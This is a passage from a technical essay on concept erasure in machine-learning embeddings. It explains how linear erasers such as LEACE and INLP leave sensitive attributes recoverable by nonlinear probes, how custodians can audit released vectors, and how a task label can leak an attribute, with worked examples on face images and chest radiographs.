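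For a record at (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so label 1 has the highest score. Records in the other quadrants likewise get their quadrant's number as their label. Labels 1 and 3 then mean S = 1, and labels 2 and 4 mean S = 0, so S can be recovered exactly from the label.

Each of the four scores has the same mean in both classes of S, so the scores do not leak S on average. S leaks when the classifier converts them into probabilities. With α = 1, the probabilities of labels 1 and 3 add up to 0.79 at the centres of the S = 1 clusters and 0.21 at the centres of the other clusters. A larger α moves these sums towards 1 and 0, respectively.

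The construction also works when several straight boundaries divide the data into regions, provided that S has a single value within each region. A softmax classifier with one label per region can identify the region, and a second classifier can then map that region to its value of S. Together the two classifiers form a small neural network with a hidden layer, so this is an instance of the general failure of linear projections to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers. It is easy to overlook because a softmax layer on fixed vectors looks like a linear model.

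To test this on real data, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies. For 15 pairs of professions, the labels predicted by ordinary profession classifiers revealed little about gender. Binary classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender through their labels revealed more, but less than the original vectors did. Classifiers trained for the same purpose with four to eight labels revealed almost all the gender information.

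This last result shows that the information was available, but does not measure how much of it a classifier trained in good faith to predict dozens of professions would reveal. The distinction matters less when the representations are released with the attribute hidden for privacy, because an adversary can train on whatever labels help most.

### What a fairness claim can rest on

*Null It Out* argued that if S is linearly guarded in the input to a network's last layer, that layer's decisions cannot depend on S. The four clusters are a counterexample when there are more than two labels. Each label's score has the same average in every class of S, but the decision that affects people depends on which score is highest, and that can still vary with S.

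A developer who erases gender from a hiring model's vectors can therefore say that no linear score built on them favours one gender on average, at least in the fitting data. This doesn't guarantee that the model shortlists equal shares of men and women. For a yes-or-no decision, the developer can partly check this with the accuracy bound, if they know the best accuracy that any linear classifier can reach. For a choice among several outcomes, they have to compare the model's decisions across groups directly. They should make this comparison with the final trained classifier, because refitting nearly doubled the gap on the biographies.

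### Inferring what a model uses by erasing it

Researchers also use erasure in amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses an attribute. They remove, say, part of speech from a model's vectors and see whether its predictions get worse. One control removes the same number of random directions, which should do less damage. Another gives the model the correct labels, which should restore its accuracy if the erasure removed only that attribute.

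Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated an influential BERT experiment with three erasers. The erasers targeted grammatical relations (41 classes), detailed part of speech (45) and coarse part of speech (12). Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy at predicting words after targeted removal, then after removing the same number of random directions. Without removal, the accuracy was 94.1%.

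| Eraser | Grammatical relations | Detailed part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For the first two attributes, INLP did less damage than random removal, so we can't tell from the experiment whether BERT uses them. INLP had applied more than 760 projections for each, while the standard BERT's vectors have 768 entries. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control in all three cases. Giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to 96.6–96.8% after LEACE and to 87.1–96.6% after INLP.

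The table also shows that the size of the effect depends on the eraser. Mean projection and LEACE remove the same linear information, and linear probes did about equally badly after either. Yet for grammatical relations, the model lost 14.6 points after mean projection and 7.3 after LEACE. The difference comes from what each method puts in place of the erased directions, so neither figure purely measures how much BERT relies on grammar. *LEACE* similarly notes that SAL alone would have led researchers to overestimate the role of part of speech in language models.

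The choice of erasure method can also change where in the network an attribute seems to matter. When the *LEACE* experiments targeted 18 part-of-speech classes in one BERT layer at a time, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, although a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. Because INLP deleted almost half of each vector, its effect at layer 6 could come from losing information other than part of speech.

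Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative. Effects measured with INLP warrant caution unless the researchers report the random control.

A null result is harder to interpret with any of these erasers. If a model predicts just as well after linear erasure, it may never have used the attribute, or its later layers may use nonlinear traces of it that the eraser left in place.

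## Testing the released vectors with nonlinear probes

Before publishing R, a custodian can carry out the attack themselves. They know S for everyone in their data, so they can train classifiers on some people's vectors and measure how well the classifiers predict S for others. The result depends on which people the custodian uses at each stage and how much effort they put into the attack.

### The procedure

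1. Decide what the adversary knows: for how many released records they have S, and whether they also see the task label Y, which can strengthen the attack. A clinic may know S for 500 of its own patients, and the company behind a popular app for millions of users.
2. Divide the people into three groups, keeping all of a person's records together. Compute W from the first group, train the attackers on the treated vectors of the second, and leave the third alone until the end. If the same person appears in two groups, a classifier can recognise that person and repeat the value of S from the training records.
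3. Train several kinds of attacker on the second group. A reasonable set is logistic regression, an RBF SVM, a neural network and boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it). Hold back part of the group to tune the settings and to pick the strongest attacker.
4. Measure that attacker on the third group. Report its AUROC, or its accuracy next to the share of the largest class.
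5. Shuffle S among the attackers' training records, retrain, and do this several times. The scores show how far from 0.5 an attacker can land by luck.
6. Repeat the test with more labelled records until the strongest attacker's score stops rising.

Logistic regression checks whether the projection did what its designers promised. The other attackers measure what a linear guarantee leaves open.

Published audits follow parts of this procedure. Akbari et al. train an RBF SVM with seven settings and a neural network from three random starts, and report the highest of the ten accuracies. If the highest score is picked on the test records, it is slightly too high on average, which errs toward overstating leakage. He et al. choose between their attackers on separate records. They also shuffle S among training records with the same task label, and count an AUROC as leakage only if it is above the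 97.5th percentile of the shuffled results. That threshold was 0.523 for a large collection of face images and 0.579 for a much smaller hospital data set.

### Three probes on the same face images

A November 2026 study by He and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of probe matters. They used CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". These attributes are not very sensitive, but they can stand in for ones that are. The researchers used photographs of a fifth of the people for exploratory analysis and left those of the other 8,142 untouched until the main experiment.

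Four pretrained image networks (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) each turned every photograph into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. In each round, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing, fitted LEACE on about 93,000 images of 4,700 others, and trained the attackers on about 23,000 images of 1,200 people who were in neither group. The table shows the range across the four networks after averaging over the 85 pairs.

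| Probe for S | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | the images used to fit LEACE | the same images | exactly 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | other people | new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | other people | new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The AUROC of 0.5 follows from how LEACE works. LEACE makes the class averages equal on the images it is fitted to, so a constant guess minimises the log loss on those images. The penalty on large coefficients makes this the only solution, so logistic regression gives every image the same score. The probe would score 0.5 for any attribute erased this way, however much information about it the vectors still contained. A custodian can therefore use this check only to confirm that the software works.

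Logistic regression does slightly better than chance on new people because the averages that LEACE made equal in one sample differ a little in another.

The neural network scores much higher because it can use differences other than those between averages. LEACE removed one of the 768 directions. On the face images, attackers who also knew the task label kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that they had on the original vectors.

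The neural network's scores are probably not the highest possible. He and colleagues used one fixed design, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, without tuning it for each attribute, and averaged its predictions over three training runs. An adversary might also have more than 23,000 labelled images. On the other hand, most CelebA attributes are plainly visible in a photograph, so a general-purpose image network probably encodes them in many ways. Less visible attributes could leave weaker traces in the vectors.

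### Why the averages differ again on new people

Let d be the true difference between the class averages of S, in coordinates where every direction has variance 1 within each class. The custodian has only N records, a share q of them in one class, so they measure d plus a sampling error. This error has a variance of about 1/(Nq(1 − q)) in each of the M dimensions. The eraser deletes the measured direction, so the part of d perpendicular to it survives.

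Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, worked out how much survives on average. They studied a shift between two devices that record the same thing, but note that erasing an attribute from unpaired records is the same problem. Let κ be the squared length of d divided by the error variance in one dimension. For unpaired records, that is

κ = Nq(1 − q)‖d‖²

If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all directions, the expected share of the squared difference that survives is

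(M − 1) · E[1/(M + 2J)]

where J is a Poisson random variable with mean κ/2. This share always lies between (M − 1)/(M + κ) and M/(M + κ). In units of the error variance, the squared length of the measured difference averages M + κ, of which M is noise and κ is signal, and the share that survives is roughly the share of noise. Mean projection, SAL and LEACE all delete the same measured direction, so the formula is the same for all three.

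When κ is much larger than M, the surviving squared difference is about

(M − 1)/(Nq(1 − q))

which is also the approximation that He and colleagues derive. It no longer depends on how large the original difference was. When κ is much smaller than M, the custodian deletes a direction that is mostly noise, and nearly all of d remains.

The next table uses the formula to show the best a linear score could do on new people after erasure. It assumes an evenly split attribute and normally distributed classes. Before erasure, the class averages are one standard deviation apart and the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.76.

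| Records used to fit the eraser | 50 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 records, erasure hardly protects new people, even against a linear attacker. The errors are larger for a rare attribute. If 5% of people have it, the custodian needs about five times as many records to reach the same precision as when half of people have it.

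A custodian may be certain that the averages differ and still be unable to remove the difference. In an example from Aimoldin and colleagues, with 256 dimensions and κ = 128, a statistical test detects the difference with probability 0.999, but deleting one direction leaves about two-thirds of the difference's squared size. Removal is harder because it depends on the direction of the difference, while the test uses only its length. Deleting more directions does not make up for a lack of data, since each additional one removes only 1/(M − 1) of what the first deletion left.

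Aimoldin and colleagues used data from 100 people who slept while wearing both a clinical recorder and a headband to erase the difference between the two devices. When they used 128 segments from a single person, about 70% of the difference remained in new people. Adding more segments per person soon stopped helping, but the remaining difference kept shrinking as they added people.

These results explain most of the linear attacker's score on CelebA. For 93,000 independent images, the approximation by He and colleagues gives a maximum AUROC of 0.55 if the attribute is evenly split and 0.62 if 5% of the images have it. A real attacker should do worse, because they have to estimate the surviving direction from their own data. But CelebA has about 20 images per person, so the sample contains less information than 93,000 independent images, and the error is probably larger than the formula implies.

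### Fitting the projection on the records it protects

Fitting the eraser on exactly the records that the custodian will release makes the class averages equal in the release itself, but it also creates a new leak. Suppose an adversary knows how the custodian fitted the eraser and knows S for every released record except one. They can try both values of S for the last record and see which makes the class averages equal.

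An adversary who knows fewer values of S can still use the same fact to estimate the others. Suppose they know S for half of the records, and both halves have the same mix of classes. The class averages are equal over all the records, so the difference between them in the unknown half must be exactly the opposite of the difference in the known half. The adversary can measure the difference where they know S, reverse it, and use it to score the other records. For 2,000 evenly split records with 768 independent, normally distributed entries, this gives an AUROC of about 0.81, even if the original vectors contained no information about S. With 100,000 records it gives about 0.55. The custodian avoids this leak by fitting the eraser on people whose vectors they do not release.

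The same effect can mislead an audit. If a custodian splits the eraser's fitting records in two, trains a linear probe on one half and tests it on the other, the probe will tend to have an AUROC below 0.5. An adversary can reverse the probe's ranking, so an AUROC of 0.2 reveals as much as one of 0.8, even though it looks like very strong protection. Training and testing the probe on people whose records were not used to fit W avoids the problem.

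### How a release can look safer than it is

The most common mistake is to rely on one weak attacker. Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network to remove an unwanted attribute from vectors, then tested whether probes could recover it. Their neural-network probes performed at chance, but an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions before probing, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The researchers concluded that the full vectors had still contained the attribute, but that the networks had been hard to train on them. A large gap between attackers is therefore a warning sign, and a custodian should also run each attacker on a version of R with fewer dimensions.

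*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows this even more directly. The researchers changed a language model's internal vectors with MiMiC, a linear map (plus a constant shift) that matches the averages and covariances of two classes. New probes then predicted with 71.3% accuracy whether a prompt was toxic, where chance is 50%. After the researchers undid the map, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing an invertible map cannot add information, so the probes had missed information that was still in the changed vectors. An adversary who knows the published map can undo it too.

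No single kind of probe is always the strongest. The same paper tests the output of its own nonlinear eraser with three kinds. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each record by a vote among the most similar training records. In the two collections of tweets, the sensitive attribute is the writer's dialect, a proxy for race.

| Data and secret | Share of the largest class | Neural network | RBF SVM | Nearest neighbours |
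| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

In the second row, a custodian who tried only the neural network would report an advantage of 2.8 points over chance and miss the nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage of 7.2 points. These tests used four-layer networks, whereas the paper's main results come from a five-layer network, the strongest in its search. The paper warns that the smaller networks common in earlier work make erasure look more effective than it is.

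Raw accuracy would rank these leaks wrongly, since the 64.1% in the third row is only one point above chance.

Unbalanced classes can also lead an attacker to give the same answer almost every time, as with the handwritten digits. He and colleagues counter this by giving both classes equal total weight when they train their attackers. A rare attribute also makes the test itself less precise. If a score is unrelated to S, and the test group has n₁ people with the attribute and n₀ without it, the standard error of the AUROC is about

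√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀)]

The standard error of the AUROC under chance is 0.018 for 1,000 people split evenly and 0.042 if only 50 of them have the attribute. In the second case, an AUROC of 0.55 is hard to tell from chance. The formula for this standard error assumes one record per person. If people have several records, the custodian can resample people many times, keeping each person's records together, and see how much the AUROC varies.

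A test on too few labelled records can miss a leak. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* checks directly whether the treated vectors are independent of race, using a test based on HSIC that raises a false alarm about one time in 20. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times out of 20 for one collection and 10 out of 20 for the other. The vectors were the same, so a custodian who stopped at 1,000 records would have wrongly concluded that they were independent of race. The remaining dependence was weak, though, and detecting it is easier than predicting a particular person's race.

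The procedure repeats the test with more records to estimate whether an attacker with more data would do better. If the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.60 to 0.66 as the custodian doubles the training group, a company with ten times as much data will probably do better than 0.66. If the AUROC stays flat over several doublings, more data of the same kind probably won't help that type of attacker much, although a different type may still improve with more data.

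Plots of the vectors cannot replace probes. Papers sometimes use methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which reduce high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, to show that two groups overlap after erasure. Akbari and colleagues reject this evidence because the methods distort distances and can make groups look more or less separate than they are.

### What success and failure prove

If R and S are independent among new people, every score that an adversary computes from R has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on them. This holds for a straight line, for a network with a billion parameters, and for a rule that someone found by accident. So if a probe trained on other people scores clearly above 0.5, R must contain information about S. The custodian does not need to understand how the probe works, and no theorem about linear guardedness can overrule the result. The score is also a lower bound, because a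 better attacker may exist. (Part of the success may come from the permitted task, if Y itself predicts S.)

A failed probe proves much less than a successful one. Each attacker searches one family of functions with limited examples and an imperfect training method, so it may miss information that is still in the vectors. After a thorough test, a custodian can say, for instance, that four tuned attackers with up to 20,000 labelled records scored no higher than 0.53. That result is useful if real adversaries resemble the ones in the test, but it does not establish nonlinear guardedness, and the custodian can't withdraw the released vectors when someone invents a better classifier.

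A probe's failure is more convincing when the probe can't fit even its training records, because a flexible network can usually memorise labels if the vectors are far enough apart. Akbari and colleagues found that by the end of their erasure process, a five-layer network's training accuracy had fallen to nearly that of a constant guess, so the classes probably overlap closely. They add that this result depends on choosing a reasonable network, since a flexible enough one could memorise almost any finite set of points.

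### Whether a strong probe does the work itself

Researchers who use probes to study neural networks often object to powerful ones, because a large probe might compute S from the vector even if the model that produced the vector never did. For example, a classifier with enough training can tell from raw pixels whether someone is wearing glasses, although the camera that recorded them does not detect glasses. So when a strong probe finds an attribute in a model's vectors, that does not show that the model computed the attribute or uses it.

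This is a serious problem in interpretability, where the question is about the model, and it is one reason to prefer simple probes or to measure how hard the attribute is for a probe to recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports one such measure, minimum description length, alongside accuracy. It is the number of bits needed to send the values of S to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to learn the classifier. An attribute that takes many examples or a complicated rule to recover has a longer description.

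The objection matters little for privacy, which depends on whether R helps an adversary predict S for someone whose S they do not know. The adversary can use as much computation as they like, and the patient is no better off because the classifier had to compute their sex from the vector instead of reading it directly.

The work needed to recover a hidden attribute matters to a data custodian only if no realistic adversary could do it. A clinic with 500 labelled patients cannot carry out an attack that needs 100,000. Repeating the test at several sample sizes shows roughly how many labelled patients an attack needs before it begins to succeed.

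A related worry is that a strong probe memorises its training labels. Large networks can do this even when the labels are random, but memorised labels do not help them classify people who were not in the training data. In the shuffled-label test, such a network should score about 0.5 on new people, however well it fits the training data.

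## When the permitted task itself predicts the attribute

A chest tube drains air that has collected around a lung (pneumothorax). In the radiographs that He and colleagues study, 39% of the images that show a pneumothorax also show a tube, compared with 1% of the rest. Suppose a hospital releases embeddings so that other centres can detect pneumothorax, but wants to hide which patients had a tube. Anyone who can detect pneumothorax from the embeddings can also make a fairly good guess at who had a tube, and no projection can prevent this without making pneumothorax harder to detect.

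### Two routes to the attribute

An adversary who imputes the sensitive attribute S from the task label Y uses only their association in the population and doesn't need the vector R. Conditional leakage is the information R adds about S once Y is known. It exists when R still depends on S among records with the same task label.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, drew this distinction for attacks on trained models and found that most such attacks reveal no more than imputation would. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use the term "fundamental leakage" for what a task's label reveals on its own. In one set of face photographs, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so users who let a service judge their attractiveness also reveal something about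 their gender.

Imputation can still harm people. Jayaraman and Evans argue that it is harmless only if the adversary already knows the population's statistics, and a release may reveal those statistics. But a custodian can prevent imputation only by refusing the task, so this risk matters mainly when deciding whether to release anything. Of the two, a better projection might reduce only conditional leakage.

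### The imputation ceiling

For binary labels, let β be the difference in task rate between the two groups of S:

β = Pr(Y = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | S = 0)

Suppose 60% of people with the attribute have the diagnosis, and 20% of people without it, so β is 0.4. An adversary who knows only Y gives everyone with the diagnosis a higher score than everyone without it. A random person with the attribute then outranks a random person without it 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time, and they tie 44% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. In general, the highest AUROC that Y alone allows is

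½ + |β|/2

which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling.

If R has no conditional leakage, no score computed from R can exceed this ceiling, even if the adversary also knows Y. The score then depends on S only through Y, and its AUROC for S is ½ + β(A − ½), where A is the probability that a random record with Y = 1 scores higher than one with Y = 0. The ceiling follows because A lies between 0 and 1. An attack that exceeds the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage. An attack below it does not show whether there is leakage, because an adversary may rank records well within each task class but badly between classes.

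A result below the ceiling can reflect a weak attacker. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to transmit face images so that the receiver can tell who is smiling but not who is male. Their attacker guessed gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable by knowing only whether each person is smiling. They concluded that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does. But an attacker who saw only the system's own smile predictions reached 57.4%, and anyone with the vectors and the task classifier can compute those predictions. The attacker trained on the vectors could therefore have done better. The comparison also does not test whether gender is predictable among people who are smiling.

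He and colleagues measure conditional leakage directly. They give the attacker both R and Y, compute the AUROC for S within each task class, and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs compared. Without conditional leakage, the expected AUROC is 0.5 in every class.

### Why a release cannot be guarded both ways

Let h be the share of records with Y = 1, and let t₁ and t₀ be the average released vectors in the two task classes. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between R and S within those classes. The law of total covariance divides the overall covariance into a part within the task classes and a part between them:

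Cov(R, S) = (1 − h)c₀ + h c₁ + Cov(Y, S)(t₁ − t₀)

R is linearly guarded overall exactly when the left side is zero, and linearly guarded within each task class exactly when c₀ and c₁ are zero. If both conditions hold, the last term is also zero, so either Y and S are not associated, or t₁ equals t₀ and R has no linear task signal. Therefore, when Y and S are associated, a release that keeps a linear task signal cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class, which is the incompatibility result of He and colleagues.

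A release that is guarded overall and still has a linear task signal must therefore contain a linear signal about S in at least one task class, strong enough to cancel the last term. That signal has to come from X. If X contains nothing about S beyond what Y implies, LEACE cannot cancel the term and removes the whole difference between the task averages. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with Y by design, so it also has to keep a signal about S within the task classes.

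Even when Y and S are not associated, LEACE may leave a linear signal about S within the task classes, because it removes only one direction for a two-class S, and c₀ and c₁ can point in different directions.

### The two-feature example with associated labels

In the worked example for RUCA, the class averages are ±(0.5, 0) for Y and ±(0.3, 0.4) for S, and all classes are equally common, so Cov(X, S) is (0.15, 0.20). If β is 0.6, the part that comes from the task label is 0.15 × (1, 0) = (0.15, 0), and the remaining (0, 0.20) is the part within the task classes. The average of the first feature therefore differs between the S groups only because of Y, and all the linear conditional leakage is in the second feature.

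The table compares the number that DCA releases with the one that RUCA approaches as its privacy weight becomes very large. The comparison assumes normal distributions with the same covariance matrix in all four combinations of Y and S, and the same difference in means between the S groups in both task classes.

| Released number | AUROC for Y | AUROC for S from R alone | AUROC for S within task classes |
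| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ (DCA) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.8X₁ − 0.6X₂ (RUCA) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

DCA's release has no conditional leakage, and its 0.68 is below the imputation ceiling of 0.80. RUCA mixes in the second feature to make the overall averages of S equal. This hides S from an adversary who sees only R, but it makes the task harder. It also lets an adversary who knows Y learn information about S that DCA's release does not contain.

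The loss on the task falls unevenly. If Δ is the gap between the task classes within each group of S, in standard deviations, the AUROC for comparing a record with Y = 1 and S = 1 to one with Y = 0 and S = 0 becomes

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

For the reverse combination, 1 + β replaces 1 − β. In the example, the AUROCs for the two combinations are 0.66 and 0.95. But 64% of the pairs that an AUROC for Y compares are of the kind that becomes harder to separate, and only 4% are of the kind that becomes easier.

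### Full independence does not settle it

Even an eraser that makes R fully independent of S can leave S recoverable from R and Y together. Suppose Y and S are independent coin flips, and R is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. R is then 1 half the time whatever S is, so no classifier can predict S from R alone better than chance. But an adversary who also knows Y can work out S exactly.

That R would be useless for the task because it is also independent of Y, but a useful release can have the same flaw. Let R be 1 for 90% of records with Y = 1 and S = 1, 70% with Y = 1 and S = 0, 30% with Y = 0 and S = 1, and 50% with Y = 0 and S = 0. R is then 1 for 60% of records whether S is 0 or 1, but for 80% of records with Y = 1 and 40% with Y = 0. Yet among records with Y = 1 and R = 0, S = 0 is three times as likely as S = 1.

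When Y and S are associated, every useful release R that is independent of S has conditional leakage. If R had no conditional leakage, its distribution in each group of S would be a mixture of the same two task-class distributions, in proportions that differ between the groups. Because R is independent of S, the two mixtures must be identical. This is possible only if R has the same distribution in both task classes, in which case it could not help predict Y.

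Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier's predictions are independent of S, its error rates in the two groups of S add up to at least |β|. In the radiographs, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax and 11% of those without one do, so β is 0.77. If a classifier flags the same share of both groups, its two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.77. Since only 7% of images show a tube, such a classifier could be wrong about 77% of those and still be 94% accurate overall.

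### Treatment history in chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested these ideas on the 19,237 radiographs, which come from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Their main network was RAD-DINO, trained on other chest radiographs. They fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested on a third. The imputation ceiling was 0.886. The last column of the table shows their alternative to LEACE, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE).

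| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, from R alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the overall attack scores 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so an audit that compares the two passes the release. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still ranks those with a tube above those without one 77% of the time, far above the study's threshold of 57.9%.

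Most of this conditional leakage is nonlinear. A logistic regression given the diagnosis reached only 0.606, and some of that came from estimation error. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same vectors it was meant to protect, logistic regression reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. Some linear signal remains even then, as expected from the incompatibility result, but it is small here.

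LEACE reduced performance much more for recipients who used a linear classifier than for those who used a neural network. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing images showing a pneumothorax and a tube from images showing neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For a pneumothorax without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Some of the drop for patients with tubes may be welcome, because classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis, and these patients have usually been diagnosed already. The drop for patients without tubes is harder to defend, because they are the patients a screening tool needs to find.

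Before erasing anything, a custodian can estimate much of the loss to recipients who use linear classifiers. The formula with Φ gives this estimate from the AUROCs within each group of S on the original vectors. For the radiographs, it predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons between patients with and without a tube, and the measured loss was 0.128. Across the 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face images, the predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss.

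### Erasing within task classes

TC-LEACE removes the signals c₀ and c₁ and leaves the part of the covariance that comes from the task label. It applies ordinary LEACE to two variables, one for each task class. Each variable equals S minus the class average of S for records in its class, and zero for all other records. Making R uncorrelated with both variables makes the average of R the same for both values of S within each task class. TC-LEACE removes at most two directions, and it changes X the least of all affine maps that equalize these averages.

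The custodian needs both labels to fit the map but neither to apply it, because they apply the same map to every record. Eid and colleagues instead fit a separate LEACE map for each task class and use a predicted label to choose between them. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) applies conditional criteria while training the network, so its method cannot be used on embeddings that already exist.

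On the radiographs, TC-LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 with almost no change in conditional leakage. It also did better than LEACE at detecting a pneumothorax when no tube was present (0.854 against 0.808), so the gain does not come only from keeping the shortcut.

An overall audit would still rank TC-LEACE as leakier, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE. That ranking is correct for an adversary who has no access to diagnoses. The argument for TC-LEACE is that recipients may predict the diagnosis anyway, so LEACE reduces task accuracy to hide an attribute they can mostly infer. I would not extend that argument to a release where few recipients can predict the diagnosis well.

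Neither method stops a neural network from recovering the attribute, and both protect only the attribute that the custodian names. Stadler and colleagues prove that protecting every attribute at once is impossible when X never determines Y with certainty. For any useful release R, there is then some attribute that R helps someone guess even if they already know Y. R improves their best guess of that attribute by at least the factor by which it improves the best guess of Y. In their experiments on face photographs, training a network to hide one attribute made others easier to infer.

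### How orthogonalization adds leakage

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method for chest radiographs. They regress the embeddings on the sensitive attributes and release only the residuals. In their tests, logistic regression's AUROC for predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507.

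For a single yes-or-no attribute, orthogonalization is equivalent to Oracle LEACE up to a constant, so it uses the true S of every released record. In the two-feature example, X₁ averages 0.3 in one group of S and −0.3 in the other, entirely because of the task label. Orthogonalization subtracts 0.3 from every record in the first group and adds 0.3 to every record in the second. Patients with the same diagnosis but different S now differ by 0.6 on average, and the AUROC for S within task classes rises from 0.50 to 0.69. A projection of X could not cause this increase, because a map that does not use S cannot add information about it.

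He and colleagues found the same effect in the radiographs. The table shows a neural network's AUROC for the tube within diagnosis groups.

| Network that computed the embeddings | Original vectors | After orthogonalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

A hospital would have protected its patients better against this attacker by releasing the original embeddings. The damage should be smaller for attributes such as sex, which is less strongly associated with most diagnoses than the tube is with pneumothorax.

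### How far the evidence goes

The medical results come from one pair of labels at one hospital. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and TC-LEACE had about 100 of them to estimate one of its two directions in a 768-dimensional space. The logistic attacker was slightly stronger after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 against 0.606), and the increase occurred only among patients without a pneumothorax. The attackers' validation data contained between one and nine images of a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to select the attacker by its performance within diagnosis groups. He and colleagues also tested only linear erasers and binary labels.

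On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly where the association was strong. In the third of attribute pairs with the largest |β|, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifiers' loss on pairs of people who differ in S. Where |β| was near zero, it was very slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all pairs was not significant by the study's own standard after correction for multiple tests.

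The finding that LEACE leaves leakage within task classes is better supported, because a second group found the same in other data. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, applied LEACE to vectors from bird photographs, biographies, tweets and online comments. They scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes that ignored the task label scored below 10 on all four data sets. Probes fitted separately within each task class scored 72, 95, 38 and 33, compared with 86, 99, 62 and 52 before erasure. These linear attacks are much stronger than those on the radiographs, perhaps because the logistic classifier there was restricted to one direction for both diagnosis groups.

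### What RUCA's privacy weight pays for

RUCA's privacy scatter B_S measures the differences between the class averages of S, including the part due to the task label Y. When Y and S are associated, raising the privacy weight p therefore penalises the task direction. This penalty may cause some of the trade-off between task and privacy in the published tests.

In the census experiment of Al and colleagues, income was the task and marital status the secret, and income probably predicts marital status. If 45% of the married people in their balanced sample have high incomes and 5% of those who never married do, with the formerly married in between, someone who knows only a person's income class could guess marital status correctly 47% of the time. At p = 16, the SVM was right 35.9% of the time. If the assumed rates are roughly correct, RUCA hid marital status better than releasing the true income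 label would, which is possible only if income itself became hard to predict. That would help explain why the release seemed to keep only about a third of the original advantage in predicting income.

Al and colleagues report only overall attack accuracy, so their results do not separate imputation from conditional leakage. Zhuang and Chang use balanced samples, where β is zero. This rules out imputation, but it also means their results do not show what happens in a population where the two labels are associated.

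A custodian can adapt RUCA as TC-LEACE adapts LEACE, by computing the between-class scatter of S separately within each task class and using the sum in place of B_S. This version still solves a generalized eigenvalue problem and, like the original, controls only averages. In the two-feature example, the new privacy scatter lies entirely along the second feature, so the method releases X₁ at every privacy weight and loses none of the task gap.

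## Removing what nonlinear classifiers can still read

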